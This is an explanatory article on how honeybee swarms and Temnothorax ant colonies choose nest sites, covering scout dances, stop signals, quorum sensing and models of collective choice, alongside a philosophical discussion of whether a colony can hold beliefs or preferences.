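# How insect colonies choose a home, and whether a colony can believe or prefer

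## What it means to say that a colony chose

Nest-site selection is how a colony of social insects finds, assesses and moves into a new home. Biologists have studied it most closely in the honeybee *Apis mellifera* and in small ants of the genus *Temnothorax*. In both, a minority of the insects act as scouts, which search for possible nest sites, inspect them and report them to their nestmates. The colony usually ends up in the best site its scouts have found, even though most scouts have seen only one. Observers naturally say that the colony chose or preferred the site. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether such a statement can be literally true, and about what it would be true of.

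### The two animals

Honeybee colonies reproduce by splitting. In late spring or early summer, the old queen leaves the hive with much of the workforce, and a daughter queen keeps the old nest with the bees that remain. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (American Scientist, 2006) gives the share that leaves as about half, and *An oligarchy of nest-site scouts triggers a honeybee swarm’s departure* (Rangel, Griffin and Seeley, 2010) gives it as roughly two thirds. The departing bees, called a swarm, settle in a beardlike cluster, usually on a nearby branch, and stay there in the open for several hours or a few days while the scouts look for a home.

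The biologist Thomas Seeley, in *An excerpt from Thomas D. Seeley's new book, Honeybee Democracy*, puts a swarm at some ten thousand workers, with several hundred of the oldest serving as scouts. Rangel and colleagues put the scouts at only about 5% of the bees and describe the rest, which do very little, as food reservoirs that keep the swarm supplied with energy. A first-rate home is a cavity of more than 20 litres, typically in a hollow tree, with a small entrance several metres off the ground. A scout that finds one flies back and advertises it with a waggle dance, which shows other bees the site's direction and distance.

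A *Temnothorax* colony is much smaller than a honeybee swarm. The colonies that Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) collected on the Dorset coast for *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* had between 80 and 200 workers each. Such colonies live in hollow acorns, rotten twigs or rock crevices. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* explains that these homes are fragile, so the ants often have to move. An ant colony therefore looks for a new home because its old one has collapsed, whereas a honeybee swarm does so because its colony has thrived. In the laboratory, the experimenter makes the ants move by taking the lid off their nest. Ant scouts lead nestmates to a promising site one at a time, and once enough ants have gathered there, they carry the rest of the colony over.

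The ants are also much quicker. In the trials reported in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (Robinson, Feinerman and Franks, 2014), the carrying typically began after 38 minutes. One honeybee swarm filmed in July 1997 danced for about 16 hours over three days before settling on one of 11 sites.

### Neither the queen nor a well-travelled scout

Despite her title, the queen does not rule the colony. She lays some 1,500 eggs on a summer day and leaves the colony's other business to the workers, and Seeley calls her the "Royal Ovipositer", a term Milius repeats in *Book Review*. *Choosing a home* (Seeley and Visscher, 2003) gives direct evidence that the workers also choose the nest site. Seeley and Visscher made artificial swarms by shaking about 7,500 workers into a box with their queen, who was shut in a cage a few centimetres across. In most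 trials she stayed in the cage throughout. The workers still found a site, settled on it and took off towards it, then came back to cluster around the queen, who could not follow. A swarm evidently needs its queen to finish the move, but she can hardly have chosen between nest boxes she had not seen.

The queen doesn't decide when the swarm leaves the hive, either. Rangel and colleagues marked scouts with paint at a nest box on a nearly treeless island in Maine, then watched for them back at the hive. Only scouts gave the vibrating signal that readies other bees for flight, and scouts were the first to give the signal that releases them. The queen has even less of a role among the ants, where workers carry her to the new nest along with the brood.

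Neither the queen nor a few scouts that visit every site and back the best one decide for the swarm. The biologists Kirk Visscher and Scott Camazine, quoted in Penn State's *Mind Swarm*, write that few if any bees get the chance to learn about several sites. In their experiment with two nest boxes, described by Robinson and colleagues in the 2014 paper, about 18% of the scouts came across both. Removing those bees neither stopped the swarms from choosing nor slowed them down. However, the two boxes were of equal quality, so comparing them could have made little difference to the choice.

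The 2014 ant experiment closed that gap by offering colonies a good, dark nest and a poor, light one. Automatic doors read each ant's radio tag, and in half of the trials they kept any ant that had entered one nest from entering the other. When the nests were well apart, all three colonies moved into the good one, whether or not the doors restricted the ants. Three other colonies, with the nests close together, mostly split between them under both conditions. Even with free access to both nests, only 13 of the 115 active ants visited both before the colony committed itself. The experiment shows that colonies can choose well when no ant has compared the two nests, though it tested only six colonies and does not show that ants are unable to compare them.

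In 2011, Robinson and colleagues proposed that each ant judges a nest against her own standard, then either recruits nestmates to it or keeps searching. Better nests meet these standards more often, so support for them builds faster.

### What a belief or a preference would be here

Suppose an experimenter gives a swarm two boxes that differ only in volume, one of 40 litres and one of 15, and the swarm moves into the larger. What would have to be true for a belief and a preference to explain the move?

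A preference-like state ranks outcomes and directs behaviour towards the higher-ranked ones. Here it would be whatever ranks a 40-litre home above a 15-litre one and steers the bees accordingly. A belief-like state carries information about the world, guides action and can be mistaken. In this case it would carry the information that the roomy box is, say, 250 metres to the north, and send the bees that way. If the experimenter removes the box just before take-off and the swarm still flies north, that belief-like state was false. An "attitude" here means a state of either kind, and its "bearer" is the thing it properly belongs to.

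These notions are deliberately thin. *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, by the philosopher Luke Roelofs, gives a similar pair of definitions. To desire something is to be disposed to intend whatever one believes will bring it about. To believe something is to be disposed to intend whatever would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Each definition depends on the other, as Roelofs admits, so a single move proves almost nothing about what a swarm believes or desires. A swarm that preferred cramped boxes but mistook the large one for the small one would have gone to the same place, and so would a swarm that simply preferred to go north.

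Repeated trials leave fewer plausible explanations for a swarm's behaviour. In the experiment that American Scientist describes, swarms faced five boxes, four of 15 litres and one of 40, which were otherwise identical. Nearly all the swarms took the large box, although their scouts never found it first, so the swarms were not simply taking the first box they found. If swarms preferred cramped boxes, nearly all of them would have had to make the same mistake.

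### Three readings of one sentence

Someone reports the result: "the swarm prefers the 40-litre box." This can mean at least three things.

Saying that a swarm "prefers" the large box can be shorthand for the fact that swarms in this situation end up there. Read this way, the statement is plainly true and attributes no attitude to the swarm. But a regular outcome alone doesn't justify describing the swarm in psychological terms. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* (Japyassú, Neco and Nunes-Neto, 2021) illustrates the problem with the Homeostat, an electronic device of four coupled units that returns to a stable state after a disturbance. Devices with slightly different settings recover at different speeds, and each device's speed stays the same from one test to the next. Biologists measure just such consistent differences in behaviour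 when they ascribe personality to animals, so by that measure the Homeostat has a personality. The example concerns personality, but the same problem arises when preference is inferred from regular behaviour alone.

The sentence can also be a report on many individual bees, like "the people in the park wanted to stay dry", which may mean only that each of them did. Read this way, it runs into the natural history. About 95% of the swarm has inspected nothing. Most of the scouts have seen one box, so they are in no position to favour it over another that they have never visited. Still, something in this reading survives. Every scout may well carry a general ranking of cavities, with roomy above cramped, and show it by dancing harder for a better box. What she lacks is the information that *this* box is the roomier of the two. The preference, then, might belong to the bees one by one while the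 comparison that puts it to use does not. (The ants complicate even this. An ant with a simple pass mark does not rank two nests that both pass.)

The sentence can also be a claim about the swarm itself. People talk this way about human institutions. Roelofs gives the example of a court that believes the defendant guilty and wants to punish such acts harshly. That description can be fair even if most of the judges do not hold all of those attitudes. Roelofs also allows for a middle category, joint attitudes, which several individuals hold together without forming a full agent. But on that account a joint belief requires all or most of the participants to hold the belief individually, so the category does not cover a comparison that hardly any scout has made.

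### Four candidates

If the choice involves attitudes, they might belong to the individual insect, the active scouts as a group, the whole colony, or nobody.

Individual insects are familiar candidates for having beliefs and preferences, since they are animals with brains, and they do all the inspecting. Another candidate is the scouts as a group, because they run the selection. Rangel and colleagues call them an oligarchy, and it is fair to ask why thousands of idle bees that contributed only sugar should share in the scouts' attitude.

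The word "superorganism" often appears in arguments that a whole colony can believe or prefer. It means a colony regarded as an organism whose members play the part of cells or organs. In Inside Science, the computer scientist James Marshall compares bee and ant colonies to a human body with its millions of cells, and adds that the individuals have the same interests as the group. The comparison has been useful in research. According to *Stephen Pratt*, an Arizona State University staff profile, it inspired Pratt's group to study colonies with ideas from psychology and economics. But it does not settle whether beliefs and preferences belong to the colony. Shared interests help to explain why natural selection could build a good collective procedure out of many insects, but they do not show that the procedure amounts to a mind, since liver cells also share interests and a liver has no mind.

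Another serious answer is that nobody chose. One argument for this is that the mechanics of recruitment explain the move completely, so beliefs and preferences add nothing to the explanation. Another is that such terms may not suit insects at any level, because it is disputed whether even single insects have beliefs or preferences. The review *Individual and collective cognition in social insects* finds that terms such as "cognition" and "intelligence", which researchers apply to both workers and colonies, may lack relevant conceptual significance, and it recommends dropping some of them.

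The answer may also differ between attitudes, as the preference could be in the scouts and the information somewhere else. It may differ between bees and ants too.

The definitions above mention information, guidance, error and ranking, but not feeling, so a bee or a swarm could satisfy them without having any experience at all. Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, treats the consciousness of ants and of ant colonies as separate questions, and argues that consciousness in one does not rule out consciousness in the other. Some philosophers disagree because they hold that one conscious being cannot be part of another. We can ask who has the preference without settling that dispute.

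### What would count in favour of the colony

Philosophers use the term "collective attribution" for ascribing an attitude to a group itself, not merely to its individual members. Anyone who defends collective attribution for insect colonies has a fair amount to prove.

A supposed belief or preference has to explain the swarm's behaviour. It should let an observer predict what the swarm will do when a new box appears or the one it favours disappears, and predict this better than a list of the swarm's past moves would.

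It also has to be a state that can be wrong. In a swarm, the most promising candidate is the number of scouts at each box, which tends to rise faster at better boxes and affects what the bees do next. This number can be misleading, for instance if a crowd happens to build up at a mediocre box before any scout has found the good one. But that bad luck alone doesn't make the number mistaken, any more than a river is mistaken when it floods the wrong field. To call it an error, the defender needs a reason to say that the number of scouts *stands for* the quality of the box, as well as helping to cause the move.

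Finally, the colony's attitude must not simply be the sum of its members' states. Sensible defenders of colony attitudes accept that everything in a colony happens through its ants or bees. They claim that the colony's state can still differ from its members' states, because it has a content that no member has or a ranking that the members do not share. The experiment with the automatic doors looks like such a case. No ant could compare the nests, but the colonies with well-separated nests still chose the better one, and Robinson and colleagues conclude that the colony compares them "as a cognitive entity".

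A sceptic can reasonably reply that a colony could settle on the better nest without anything in it representing that nest as better. Support for the two nests may grow at different speeds until one wins, just as a footrace picks out the fastest runner quite reliably without anything in the race believing that she is the fastest. To answer this, the defender has to examine what a scout does after she has seen a site, how support for one site affects support for another, and whether the insects respond to the running totals or merely produce them.

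## How honeybee scouts find, report and abandon sites

Any representation of a nest site's quality in a swarm must begin with a single scout, because hardly any other bee has visited the site. A scout finds a site herself or learns of it from another bee's dance, inspects it, flies home and may dance for it. She makes the trip a few more times, usually dancing less after each one, and then loses interest.

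### One scout's report

Scouts search widely. Seeley and Buhrman (1999), in *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees*, decoded the dances on three swarms and found that the reported sites were about two kilometres away on average.

A scout that reaches a cavity inspects it thoroughly. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) report that bees assess at least six properties, including volume and entrance size. At nest boxes on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, first inspections lasted about 15 minutes, and scouts spent about as long in small boxes as in large ones.

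The scout returns to the surface of the swarm and reports the site by waggle dance. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen from side to side, then circles back to where she began. A dance can contain many of these circuits. The length of the run corresponds to the distance to the site, according to American Scientist. The run's angle from the vertical matches the angle between the site and the sun.

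On the morning of 17 July 2007, a scout on Appledore found a 40-litre box. An observer caught her there in a net and marked her with red paint. She stayed about ten minutes, flew the 240 metres back to the swarm and danced 162 circuits in six minutes. By the time she finished, 23 bees were outside the box. Another scout had found a 15-litre box, 40 metres from the big one, at almost the same moment. She had returned to the swarm but had not danced, and no bees were outside the smaller box.

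Scouts dance more circuits for better sites. Seeley and Buhrman filmed the dances on two swarms while scouts were visiting a 40-litre box and a 15-litre box. Dances for the large box averaged 37.5 circuits on one swarm and 34.8 on the other, compared with 14.2 and 13.3 for the small one. Halfway through, they swapped the volumes of the boxes, so neither the location nor a particular group of bees can explain the difference. Scouts from the large box danced for about twice as long and fitted in more circuits per second because they hurried back to the start of each run, which makes a dance look lively.

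Individual scouts, however, report erratically. In seven trials with marked bees, 41 scouts from a 40-litre box averaged 89 dance circuits over all their trips, while 37 scouts from a 15-litre box averaged 29. But one in five scouts from the large box never danced, while about half of those from the small box did dance. In random draws of one scout from each box, the scout from the large box had danced more about 81% of the time. With six scouts from each box, the group from the large box had danced more in all 40 draws. A single dance is therefore weak evidence of a site's quality, but the combined dancing of even six bees is very good evidence.

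### From many sites to one

The zoologist Martin Lindauer discovered this use of the dance in the 1950s, while he was a postdoctoral student in Munich. He noticed bees dancing on a swarm outside his institute. They carried no pollen or nectar, so they were probably not advertising food. He spent days watching several swarms, noting the location each new dancer reported and marking her with paint so he would not count her twice. The dances indicated many sites at first but only one by the end. Sometimes Lindauer managed to run beneath the departing swarm to its new home, which was always where the last dances had pointed.

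Of the 19 swarms he studied, 17 took off only after the dancers had become unanimous. The other two left with their dancers still split between two sites. One of them seemed to go through a tug-of-war in the air, as rival groups of scouts tried to steer it in different directions. (Unanimity turns out not to be what triggers take-off: scouts respond to a quorum, a sufficient number of bees at one site.)

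Lindauer also tested which features of a site mattered to scouts. He offered a swarm two hives of equal size, one sheltered by brush and one exposed. Between 20 and 30 scouts visited the sheltered hive and danced vigorously for it, while three visited the exposed hive and danced sluggishly. When he moved the brush to the other hive, the few scouts visiting that hive began to dance vigorously and the scouts from the first hive stopped. His evidence about volume was weaker. A small swarm had refused a full-sized box and later accepted one half the size, but Seeley (1977) pointed out that Lindauer had not controlled for the shape of the box or the temperature inside.

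Lindauer had recorded only each scout's first dance, so he could not tell how the dancers had come to agree. To find out, Seeley and Buhrman chilled the bees in three small swarms until they stopped moving, glued a label to each one and later filmed every dance. Extracting and analysing the data took more than 250 hours per swarm.

| | Swarm 1 | Swarm 2 | Swarm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees in the swarm | 3,252 | 2,357 | 3,649 |
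| Bees that danced | 73 | 47 | 149 |
| Sites reported | 13 | 5 | 11 |
| Place of the chosen site in order of discovery | 9th | 2nd | 7th |
| Dancers that danced for only one site | 86% | 83% | 76% |

Each swarm needed 12 to 16 hours of dancing over three days. The second swarm included some bees from the first, so the three cases are not quite independent.

In swarms 1 and 2, only one site attracted strong support. In swarm 3, the one from July 1997, support was divided. Site A led early but lost support within hours. On the first evening, 13 bees were dancing for site B and 9 for site G. The counts stayed close the next morning until G began to pull ahead, and then rain stopped the dancing for the day. On the third morning every dancer favoured G, and the swarm took off towards it just before noon.

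### Why the losing side falls silent

Site B had more than a dozen supporters on the first evening and none by the last morning. Most bees that first danced for a losing site (67% to 80%) had stopped dancing by the last hour, and the rest (20% to 33%) had switched to the winner. Death does not explain such losses of support, since only 3 of the 47 dancers in swarm 2 had gone missing by the end.

A scout's urge to dance probably runs down by itself, however good her site is. In the three labelled swarms, between 19% and 48% of the bees that had first danced for the winning site were no longer dancing in the last hour. Most scouts for losing sites don't seem to stop because they have come across a livelier dance for a better one. In a later study of six swarms, 23 of the 27 scouts that gave up on a losing site did so before they had followed a dance for any other.

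A scout's dance shortens by a roughly constant number of circuits each time she returns to the swarm. American Scientist gives the loss as about 15 circuits per return, and a later study of 51 dancing scouts found an average of about 17. This steady loss widens the gap in total dancing between good and mediocre sites. Suppose one scout starts at 90 circuits and another at 45, and each loses 15 per trip. The scout from the better site dances 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits in all, and the other dances 45 + 30 + 15 = 90, so a twofold difference in the first dance becomes a 3.5-fold difference in total. With a loss of 17 per trip, the totals are 285 and 84, a ratio of 3.4.

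A scout that dances *N* circuits after its first trip and *d* fewer after each later one performs about *N*(*N* + *d*)/(2*d*) circuits in total. The total grows roughly with the square of *N*, because scouts from better sites make longer dances and more of them. In a steeper example from *American Scientist*, first dances of 90 and 30 circuits lead to a sevenfold difference in the total. The magazine calls this effect "nearly exponential", which overstates the growth when the loss per trip is constant.

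Real scouts are less regular than those in the worked example. Of the 51 scouts that danced, 24 danced on just one return and only one danced on as many as six. Across all marked scouts, including those that never danced, the average was about 49 circuits on the first return from the large box and 20 from the small one, a ratio of 2.5. Over all returns the ratio was about 3. The decline in dancing therefore favours the better site, but much less than in the example.

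Most of the amplification comes from recruitment. More dancing for a site brings more scouts to it, and some of them come back and dance for it too, creating positive feedback. Every dancer soon stops dancing, so a site keeps its support only if its dancers recruit replacements at least as fast as they drop out. The swarm has a limited number of uncommitted scouts, so a growing group at one site leaves fewer for the others.

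Scouts can do all this without comparing sites, or even dances. When biologists timed which dances scouts followed, the scouts divided their time between two sites in proportion to the amount of dancing for each, regardless of which site they had danced for themselves. Camazine, Visscher and Finley (1999), in *House-hunting by honey bee swarms*, likewise concluded that the choice depends more on positive feedback and dancers dropping out than on direct comparison. Dancers stop on their own, but other bees also give them stop signals, brief vibrations that make them more likely to stop.

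### How often the swarm gets it right

To test how well swarms choose a home, Seeley and Buhrman needed a nest box that bees would find acceptable but not ideal. They first widened the entrance of a 40-litre box from 15 to 60 square centimetres, but the scouts deserted it. Cutting the volume to 15 litres worked better. Three swarms had access to both kinds of box, and their scouts built up in number at the 40-litre one. The experimenters then widened that box's entrance to make it less attractive, and each swarm turned to the 15-litre box and eventually took off towards it. One left within an hour of the change.

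In the main experiment, five swarms could each choose between one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes, and four of the swarms chose the large box. If swarms picked boxes at random, the chance of exactly that result would be 0.0064. The first swarm chose the large box even though it had found one of the small boxes nearly four hours before finding the large one.

In the swarm that failed, the two scouts that discovered the 40-litre box, the best site available, did not dance. The rest of the swarm learned nothing from them and settled on a 15-litre box. It seems to be uncommon for discoverers not to dance. In the later trials with marked bees, 12 of the 14 scouts that discovered a box danced after their first visit, compared with 35 of the 64 that arrived later.

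Seeley and Buhrman called the large box "best" because bees prefer such boxes, as they acknowledge. Their experiment therefore shows that a swarm usually ends up with the kind of site its scouts like most, but it doesn't test whether such sites help a colony survive. Unpublished survival figures suggest that they do. About 74% of colonies in 40-litre hives live through the winter, against 28% in 15-litre hives.

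### A model with two hundred scouts

The philosopher Christian List, who also has a theory of when groups count as agents, worked with Elsholtz and Seeley on a computer model of the process. List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, wanted to know how scouts with unreliable judgement could produce such reliable choices. Their model has 200 scouts, five sites and a series of time steps. At each step, a scout that is not dancing has some chance of finding site *j* and starting to dance for it. That chance is

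*p*ⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼ + λ*f*ⱼ

Here πⱼ is her chance of finding the site without help, and *f*ⱼ is the share of all scouts, idle ones included, that are dancing for it at that moment. λ, between 0 and 1, is how much she relies on the others.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and a scout searching on her own has a 5% chance of finding each site. Of the 200 scouts, 60 are dancing for the best site, 20 for the second best and none for the other three. An idle scout's chance of taking up the best site is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.25. For the second best it is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.09, and for each of the others 0.01. Her chance of staying idle is therefore 0.63. Of the 120 idle scouts, about 30 would start dancing for the best site and 11 for the second best. If the scouts ignored each other (λ = 0), each of the five sites would gain about six dancers.

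Other scouts' dances affect where a scout goes, but how long she then dances depends on her own judgement. In the model, the length of her dance is the site's true quality multiplied by a random error, whose size depends on σ. List and colleagues gave the five sites qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10, so the top two are hard to tell apart. If one scout visits each of those two, the scout from the better site will dance longer only about 65% of the time even when scouts are fairly accurate (σ = 0.2), and 53% of the time when they are inaccurate (σ = 1).

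The swarm does far better than that. The table shows how often the best site won in 250 runs. A "lead" means the best site had more dancers than any other site at the end. A "clear win" means it had more than twice as many as its nearest rival, with over a fifth of the scouts dancing.

| Reliance on others | Accurate scouts: lead | Accurate scouts: clear win | Noisy scouts: lead | Noisy scouts: clear win |
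|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (λ = 0.8) | 250 | 246 | 237 | 199 |
| Medium (λ = 0.5) | 226 | 104 | 220 | 94 |
| Low (λ = 0.2) | 176 | 11 | 190 | 7 |

Scouts' reliance on one another matters more here than their individual accuracy. In nearly all cases where the best site did not win clearly, no other site did either, and in the few remaining cases a worse site won.

A site of quality 10 can decisively beat a site of quality 9 without any scout comparing the two. At λ = 0.8, each dancer recruits on average 0.8 times the idle share of the scouts at every step. A dance for the best site lasts about ten steps, so it recruits at least one new dancer on average as long as at least 12.5% of the scouts are idle. A dance for the second-best site lasts about nine steps and needs 13.9%. As support for the best site grows, the idle share falls below 13.9%, and support for the second-best site declines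 because its dancers no longer replace themselves. If the scouts ignored each other, support would settle at roughly 10 to 9, with no clear winner.

List and colleagues then let the scouts copy. A copying scout joins a dance without judging the site herself, and the length of her dance doesn't depend on the site's quality. When every scout copied and λ was 0.8, the swarm still converged, but in the run they describe it converged on the second-worst site, which had happened to gain some early support. Any other site could have won the same way. Across many runs, the best site won consistently only if enough scouts judged for themselves. At λ = 1, scouts rely entirely on others and can find only sites that already have dancers, so no dancing ever starts.

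### The link to Condorcet's jury theorem

List and colleagues connect these results to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century. Suppose jurors judge independently whether a defendant is guilty, and each has the same better than even chance of being right. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows, because the jurors' errors differ and tend to cancel out. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 jurors is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if all the other jurors copy one juror, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however large the jury.

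Like the jurors in Condorcet's theorem, scouts need to make independent errors if the group is to choose well. But scouts don't all judge the same question, most of them see only one site, and the length of a dance counts as well as the number of dancers. In the model, the site a scout dances for depends on the other scouts, which concentrates attention on a few sites. She alone determines how long she dances, which keeps an early accident from growing into a consensus.

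The model also assumes that all scouts judge sites by the same standard and differ only in which sites they have seen and how accurately they judge them. This fits the idea that each bee has a standard for ranking homes, but that the comparison of particular sites does not happen within individual bees. The simulations cannot confirm this idea, because the shared standard is one of their assumptions.

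Observations give some support to the model's requirement that scouts be independent. Scouts that arrive at a box after its discoverer spend a long time inspecting it, and many then don't dance. One marked bee spent 25 minutes in the 40-litre box that the red-painted scout had advertised, then returned to the swarm and did not dance. Later visitors are less likely to dance for a site than its discoverer, which works against copying but also suggests that a scout's report depends on more than the site itself. Biologists don't know whether later visitors dance less because other bees are at the box or because they followed a dance to get there.

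## How stop signals and a quorum settle the swarm's choice

Scouts gradually lose the urge to dance on their own, but that may not settle a contest between two good sites, because both groups of dancers can recruit replacements as fast as they lose members. But scouts also give stop signals, mainly to dancers for rival sites. The contest ends when one site has a quorum, which is enough bees for scouts to stop recruiting and start preparing the swarm to fly.

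### Who stops whom

Biologists knew of the stop signal in foraging bees before they found it in swarms. A bee attacked at a food source flies home and gives the signal to bees dancing for that source. According to *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, a single signal makes a dancer pause but seldom ends her dance, while repeated signals reduce recruitment.

A team of biologists and computer scientists looked for stop signals among house-hunting bees and published the results in December 2011. They filmed 40 dancing scouts in close-up on two swarms, and 23 of the dancers received a total of 109 stop signals. The sender usually followed the dancer for about three circuits, then lunged and pressed her head against the dancer while vibrating for a fifth of a second. Dancers that received signals stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the first signal.

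To find out whether stop signals end dances or just tend to come late in them, the team recorded another 109 dances on three more swarms. The 525 stop signals were concentrated near the ends of the dances. Even in long dances, most came in the last circuits. If signals and endings had merely both become more likely as a dance went on, long dances should have had many signals by the middle. This is good evidence that the signals end dances, though the team only watched and did not deliver any signals.

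The main experiment took place on an island without natural nest cavities. The team gave each of two swarms a choice between two identical boxes and painted the scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. At the swarm, they filmed the dances and followed one dancer at a time with a microphone, so they could hear each signal and see which bee gave it. Painted bees gave 94.5% of the signals, so nearly all the signals came from scouts.

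| | Signals from scouts for the other box | Signals from scouts for the dancer's own box |
|---|---|---|
| While the choice was open | 213 | 24 |
| After the choice was made | 185 | 210 |

The two rows cover the periods before and after the start of piping, a signal that tells the other bees to prepare for flight. Before piping, 90% of the stop signals came from the rival side, far more than expected from the numbers of pink and yellow scouts. Afterwards, the rival side's share was in line with those numbers.

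Two further swarms were given only one box. While they were still choosing, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes. Once piping had begun, the figures were 86% with one box and 77% with two. A rival site therefore makes stop signals more common, but only until the swarm has chosen. The later signals stop scouts from dancing for any site, and the team suggested that this keeps the scouts at the swarm so that they are there when it leaves.

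In cross-inhibition, supporters of one option suppress supporters of another, and both two-box swarms showed this clearly. How a scout recognises a rival dancer is unknown, but she may read the dance or smell the site on the dancer. She doesn't need the paint, because unpainted bees had given stop signals on the earlier swarms. Because the boxes were identical, the experiment couldn't test whether scouts from a better site give more stop signals.

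### When two equal sites deadlock

With two equally good sites, a swarm would do well to pick either and get on with it. A mathematical model suggests that stop signals make this possible. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, describe a swarm by three fractions of its scouts: *A* support one site, *B* support the other and *U* are uncommitted. For two sites of equal value *v*, and leaving out random variation, the equations are

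d*A*/d*t* = *vU* − *A*/*v* + *vAU* − *sAB*

d*B*/d*t* = *vU* − *B*/*v* + *vBU* − *sAB*

*U* = 1 − *A* − *B*

The left-hand side of the first equation is the rate at which support for the first site changes over time *t*. The site's value *v* is an abstract score, not a volume in litres. Uncommitted scouts find the site on their own at a rate *vU*. Supporters give it up at a rate *A*/*v*, which is slower for a better site. The term *vAU* is recruitment, which needs both a supporter and an uncommitted scout. The last term, *sAB*, covers meetings between supporters of different sites in which a stop signal makes one of them uncommitted again, and *s* is the strength of stop-signalling.

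Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens to a small lead, *D* = *A* − *B*:

d*D*/d*t* = (*vU* − 1/*v*)*D*

The lead grows only if *vU* is greater than 1/*v*, that is, if a typical supporter recruits faster than she gives up. The stop-signal terms cancel out because each side loses the same number of scouts to the other's signals. Stop signals work indirectly, by keeping more scouts uncommitted. The larger group then recruits more of those scouts, while the smaller one has lost a larger share of its members.

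Deadlock breaks once *U* exceeds 1/*v*². At exactly that point, *A* and *B* both equal (*v*² − 1)/(2*v*²). Putting these values into the first equation and setting the rate of change to zero gives the critical strength of stop-signalling:

*s** = 4*v*³/(*v*² − 1)²

This threshold is 3.56 for two sites of value 2 and 1.69 for two sites of value 3. At *s* = 2, the swarm therefore stays undecided between the two poorer sites but chooses one of the two better ones. If *v* is 1 or less, no amount of stop-signalling breaks the deadlock, since *U* can't exceed 1.

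The equations also give the point at which support settles:

| Value of both sites | Stop-signalling *s* | Scouts for the leading site | Scouts for the other site | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 41% | 41% | 19% |
| 3 | 2 | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Even after the swarm breaks the deadlock, it chooses a site only if the leading group is large enough to reach the quorum. If the quorum were 55% of the scouts, the swarm in the last row would have a clear favourite but would not leave for it.

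Pais and colleagues see an advantage in staying undecided between two poor sites. Uncommitted scouts can go on searching, and in a simulation the swarm stayed deadlocked until a better third site turned up, then chose that one. But a swarm can't wait for ever, since it lives on the honey its bees carried from the old hive. Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, explain that if no better site appeared, the bees could increase their stop-signalling until it crossed the threshold, and so settle for one of the poor sites. For two sites of value 2, raising *s* from 2 to 4 moves support from an even split to two to one. Neither paper reports observations of bees increasing their stop-signalling in this way.

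The evidence that real swarms wait in this way is thin. Pais and colleagues cite an experiment in which swarms usually chose one 40-litre box over four of 15 litres, even when they had found a small box first. But they also mention an older explanation, that recruitment to a mediocre site is slow enough for a good site to overtake it, without deadlock. That result fits both explanations. A sharper test would be to give some swarms two equally good boxes and others two equally poor ones, and see whether only the second group put off choosing.

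### When stop signals do harm

Unequal sites bring a different risk, that the swarm will choose the worse one. Suppose one site has a value of 3 and the other 2.9, and each value sets the rates of discovery, recruitment and abandonment for its site. At *s* = 2, support in the model can settle in only one way, with about 70% of scouts at the better site and 20% at the worse. At *s* = 3.4, it can also settle with about 70% at the worse site and 17% at the better, so early luck could decide the outcome.

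Strong stop-signalling helps a swarm reach a decision but makes it worse at telling similar sites apart. The smallest difference in value that guarantees a win for the better site grows roughly in proportion to the average value of the two, a pattern psychologists call Weber's law. For example, a person who can just tell 100 grams from 105 will need a difference of about 10 grams at 200. In the model, stronger stop-signalling increases the difference required relative to the average.

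Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, show that with the rates Pais and colleagues chose, a modelled swarm can't break a deadlock among more than two equally good sites. When there is a third equal site, C, its supporters send stop signals to supporters of both A and B. They silence more scouts in whichever of those two groups is larger, which reduces any lead it has.

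They get round this by letting recruitment and stop-signalling grow stronger together. Their ratio *r* is the strength of these interactions relative to scouts' finding and abandoning sites on their own. With three sites, each of value 5, the swarm stays deadlocked at *r* = 1 and always picks a site at *r* = 10. At *r* = 3, it can stay deadlocked or choose, depending on whether one site gains a big enough lead. The value of *r* that guarantees a choice rises with the square of the number of sites, so a large set of equal options could leave the swarm deadlocked.

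But when one site is better than the others, a high *r* can let a worse one win. Reina and colleagues suggest that scouts might interact little at first and more later. Real swarms may also avoid the worst of the problem because they seldom have many strong contenders. Of the three swarms whose bees Seeley and Buhrman labelled, only one had a serious contest, between two sites.

Stop signals are not the only conceivable way out of a deadlock. March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel (2025), in *Symmetry breaking in collective decision-making through higher-order interactions*, leave them out altogether. Uncommitted agents in their model can find an option alone, learn of it from one supporter, or learn of it from two supporters acting together. For each of two equal options, support *x* changes as

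d*x*/d*t* = π*x*₀ − *x* + (λ₁*x* + λ₂*x*²)*x*₀

where *x*₀ is the uncommitted fraction, π is the rate of independent discovery, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the strengths of persuasion by single supporters and by pairs. The rate at which supporters give up sets the unit of time.

If supporters persuade only individually (λ₂ = 0) and there is any independent discovery, the two options end up with equal support. Persuasion by pairs changes this because the *x*² term gives the larger group more than its proportional share of recruits. With π = 0.05, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 4, one option ends up with about 73% of the agents and the other with 2%. So a swarm's choice between equal sites is not enough to establish that stop signals broke the tie. The case for stop signals is stronger in honeybees because biologists have watched scouts give them to their rivals, whereas March-Pons and colleagues tested group persuasion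 only in simulations.

### A crowd at the box

None of these models explains how a scout knows when the swarm has decided. Lindauer had seen most swarms leave after their dancers became unanimous, so scouts might check the dances for a consensus. They might instead notice how many bees are at their own site. Seeley and Visscher compared the two ideas in their experiment with caged queens on Appledore Island.

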